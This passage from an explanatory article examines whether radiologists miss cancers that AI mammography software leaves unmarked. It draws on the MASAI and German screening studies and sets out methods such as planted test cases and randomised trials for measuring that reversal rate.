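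Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard screening group, and there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, according to Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. The trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*.

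Even a clear gain would not show that radiologists catch the AI's misses. The totals in the next table match the sensitivities measured in MASAI (73.8% and 80.5%), but the split between marked and unmarked cancers is invented.

| Cancers | Number | Found without AI | Found with AI if r is 0 | Found with AI if r is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 85 | 66.3 | 73.0 | 76.4 |
| Unmarked | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
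| All | 100 | 73.8 | 80.5 | 80.5 |

In the last column, radiologists miss 73% of the unmarked cancers, up from 50% without AI. The total still improves because they find ten more of the marked ones, which is the trade-off in the break-even condition. The last two columns have the same total, so we can't tell from a trial's overall result which is closer to the truth.

Comparing only the low-scoring cancers would not settle the matter either, because in MASAI the effect of the AI's output on them is mixed with that of single reading.

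### Cancers behind a "normal" tag

The closest field data on unmarked cancers come from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), which followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. The software tagged more than half of the examinations "normal". It also had a "safety net" alert, which prompted radiologists to look again at examinations they had judged unsuspicious but the AI had rated highly suspicious.

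Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. The AI group included every examination that at least one of the two readers reported in that viewer. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%.

Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". Human reviewers would have missed every cancer in them, so W on these cancers would have been 100%, but the increase in detection would still have been 16.7%. A screening service could therefore report nearly the same success whether its radiologists caught some of the cancers in these examinations or none.

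The software also analysed the examinations in the control group, where the viewers did not show its results, so examinations with the same tag can be compared between the groups. The table gives rates per 100,000 examinations that the AI tagged as normal.

| Outcome | AI group (154,891 examinations) | Control group (107,164 examinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 5,186 | 5,089 |
| Recall | 1,230 | 1,084 |
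| Biopsy | 53 | 80 |
| Cancer found | 13 | 23 |

The last row represents 20 cancers in the AI group and 25 in the control group. If the same number of women in each group had a cancer that radiologists would find without AI, radiologists in the AI group missed about 45% of these cancers. That happens to equal the minimum reversal rate calculated from the British experiment by Taib and colleagues.

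The agreement is probably partly luck. A rough 95% interval for the German figure runs from 0 to 69%. The rates in the table are unadjusted, and the groups were not randomised. Some radiologists saw the tags in the worklist, read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. The AI viewer lacked some features that help with suspicious images, such as synchronised zoom. If a radiologist noticed something in an examination tagged "normal" and moved to her usual viewer to examine it, the cancer could end up in the control group without the tag having misled anyone.

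The first two rows also count against a strong influence. Radiologists who were reassured by the tag should have sent fewer of these women to a consensus conference and recalled fewer, but both rates were slightly higher in the AI group. However, for 59% of the women in that group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer. The other reader could catch what that reader had missed, so the influence on an individual reader may have been larger than the comparison suggests.

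Radiologists read examinations tagged as normal in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. The tag may not explain this difference, because normal images may be easier to read and the researchers could not measure reading times without AI. They describe the study period as a learning phase and say that radiologists' behaviour may change as they become familiar with the system.

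Radiologists accepted the safety net alerts more readily than the AI's flags in ScreenTrustCAD. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The software issued these alerts only for the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations, whereas the AI in ScreenTrustCAD flagged about 5.5%. Radiologists may therefore be more willing to follow alerts that are rarer and more often right.

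### Measuring the rate in service

A hospital could have radiologists record a judgment before they open the AI output, then count how often they change right answers to wrong ones. Pesapane, who recommends this order of reading, also wants radiologists to write a line every time they overrule the AI or drop their own judgment for its answer. Pesapane suggests that after a year these notes would show where the tool fails in their department. The notes can't include cases where a radiologist would have disagreed with the AI but saw its answer before forming her own.

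The recorded first judgment differs from an unaided one. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow in which readers' first search covered less of the image when they knew software would check it afterwards. This would make N too high. Anchoring on the first judgment could also make r too low for a hospital where radiologists normally see the AI's output first. The hospital would also have to follow up every woman whose radiologist withdrew a suspicion after seeing that the AI had marked nothing, because otherwise it would record an overturned right answer as a sensible correction.

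Planted test cases avoid the wait for follow-up because their true answers are known from the start. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method as a routine audit. To measure r, a hospital would insert real cancers that its AI had left unmarked and show the AI's output for a random half of them. If the true miss rates were 29% without the AI and 61% with it, a test with 50 such cancers would measure the 32-point difference with a margin of error of about 26 points. With 200 cancers, the margin would fall to 13 points, but one hospital would need three years to collect that many readings at the pace of the original experiment.

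The result also depends on which cancers the hospital plants. If it used only cancers found at screening, N would be too low, because somebody had already managed to detect each of them. Including cancers that became visible only in hindsight would raise N. Radiologists who know that some patients are fictitious may also read more carefully, especially if, as in the original experiment, they find out each time they have caught a test case.

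The remaining method is to wait for interval cancers and check whether the AI had marked them. This uses real patients and the AI's natural errors, but many of these cancers were not visible at screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reviewed 119 interval cancers and found no abnormality on 69% of the earlier mammograms, even in retrospect. Suppose an AI leaves 100 cancers unmarked, of which radiologists find 30 and 70 surface later, so W is 70%. If 69% of those 70, or 48, were invisible at screening, radiologists missed only 22 of the 52 visible cancers, or 42%. Even that figure may be too high, because reviewers who know that a woman developed cancer may see signs that nobody could reasonably have acted on. However, missed slow cancers that have not surfaced by the end of follow-up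 are left out, which makes W too low.

Any measured rate can also go out of date when the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. The update mainly helped with cancers that radiologists had already found. If 70 of every 100 cancers are found at screening and 30 appear later, interval cancers would make up nearly four fifths of the cancers without the highest score, up from roughly two thirds. W could therefore rise after an update even if the AI makes fewer errors and radiologists read as carefully as before.

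The best measurement would come from a service that runs the AI on every examination but randomly decides which radiologists see its output. Comparing the unmarked cancers in the two groups would avoid the self-selection that complicates the German results. Invisible cancers would be about equally common in both groups, so they would not bias the difference. The study would have to be very large, because if one woman in 1,000 has an unmarked cancer, 200,000 women would provide only 100 such cancers per group.

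In November 2026, England launched a trial of AI in breast screening that is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If half of them had AI-supported reading and the AI left a cancer unmarked in one woman in 1,000, that group would include about 350 such cancers, compared with 14 in the British reader study.
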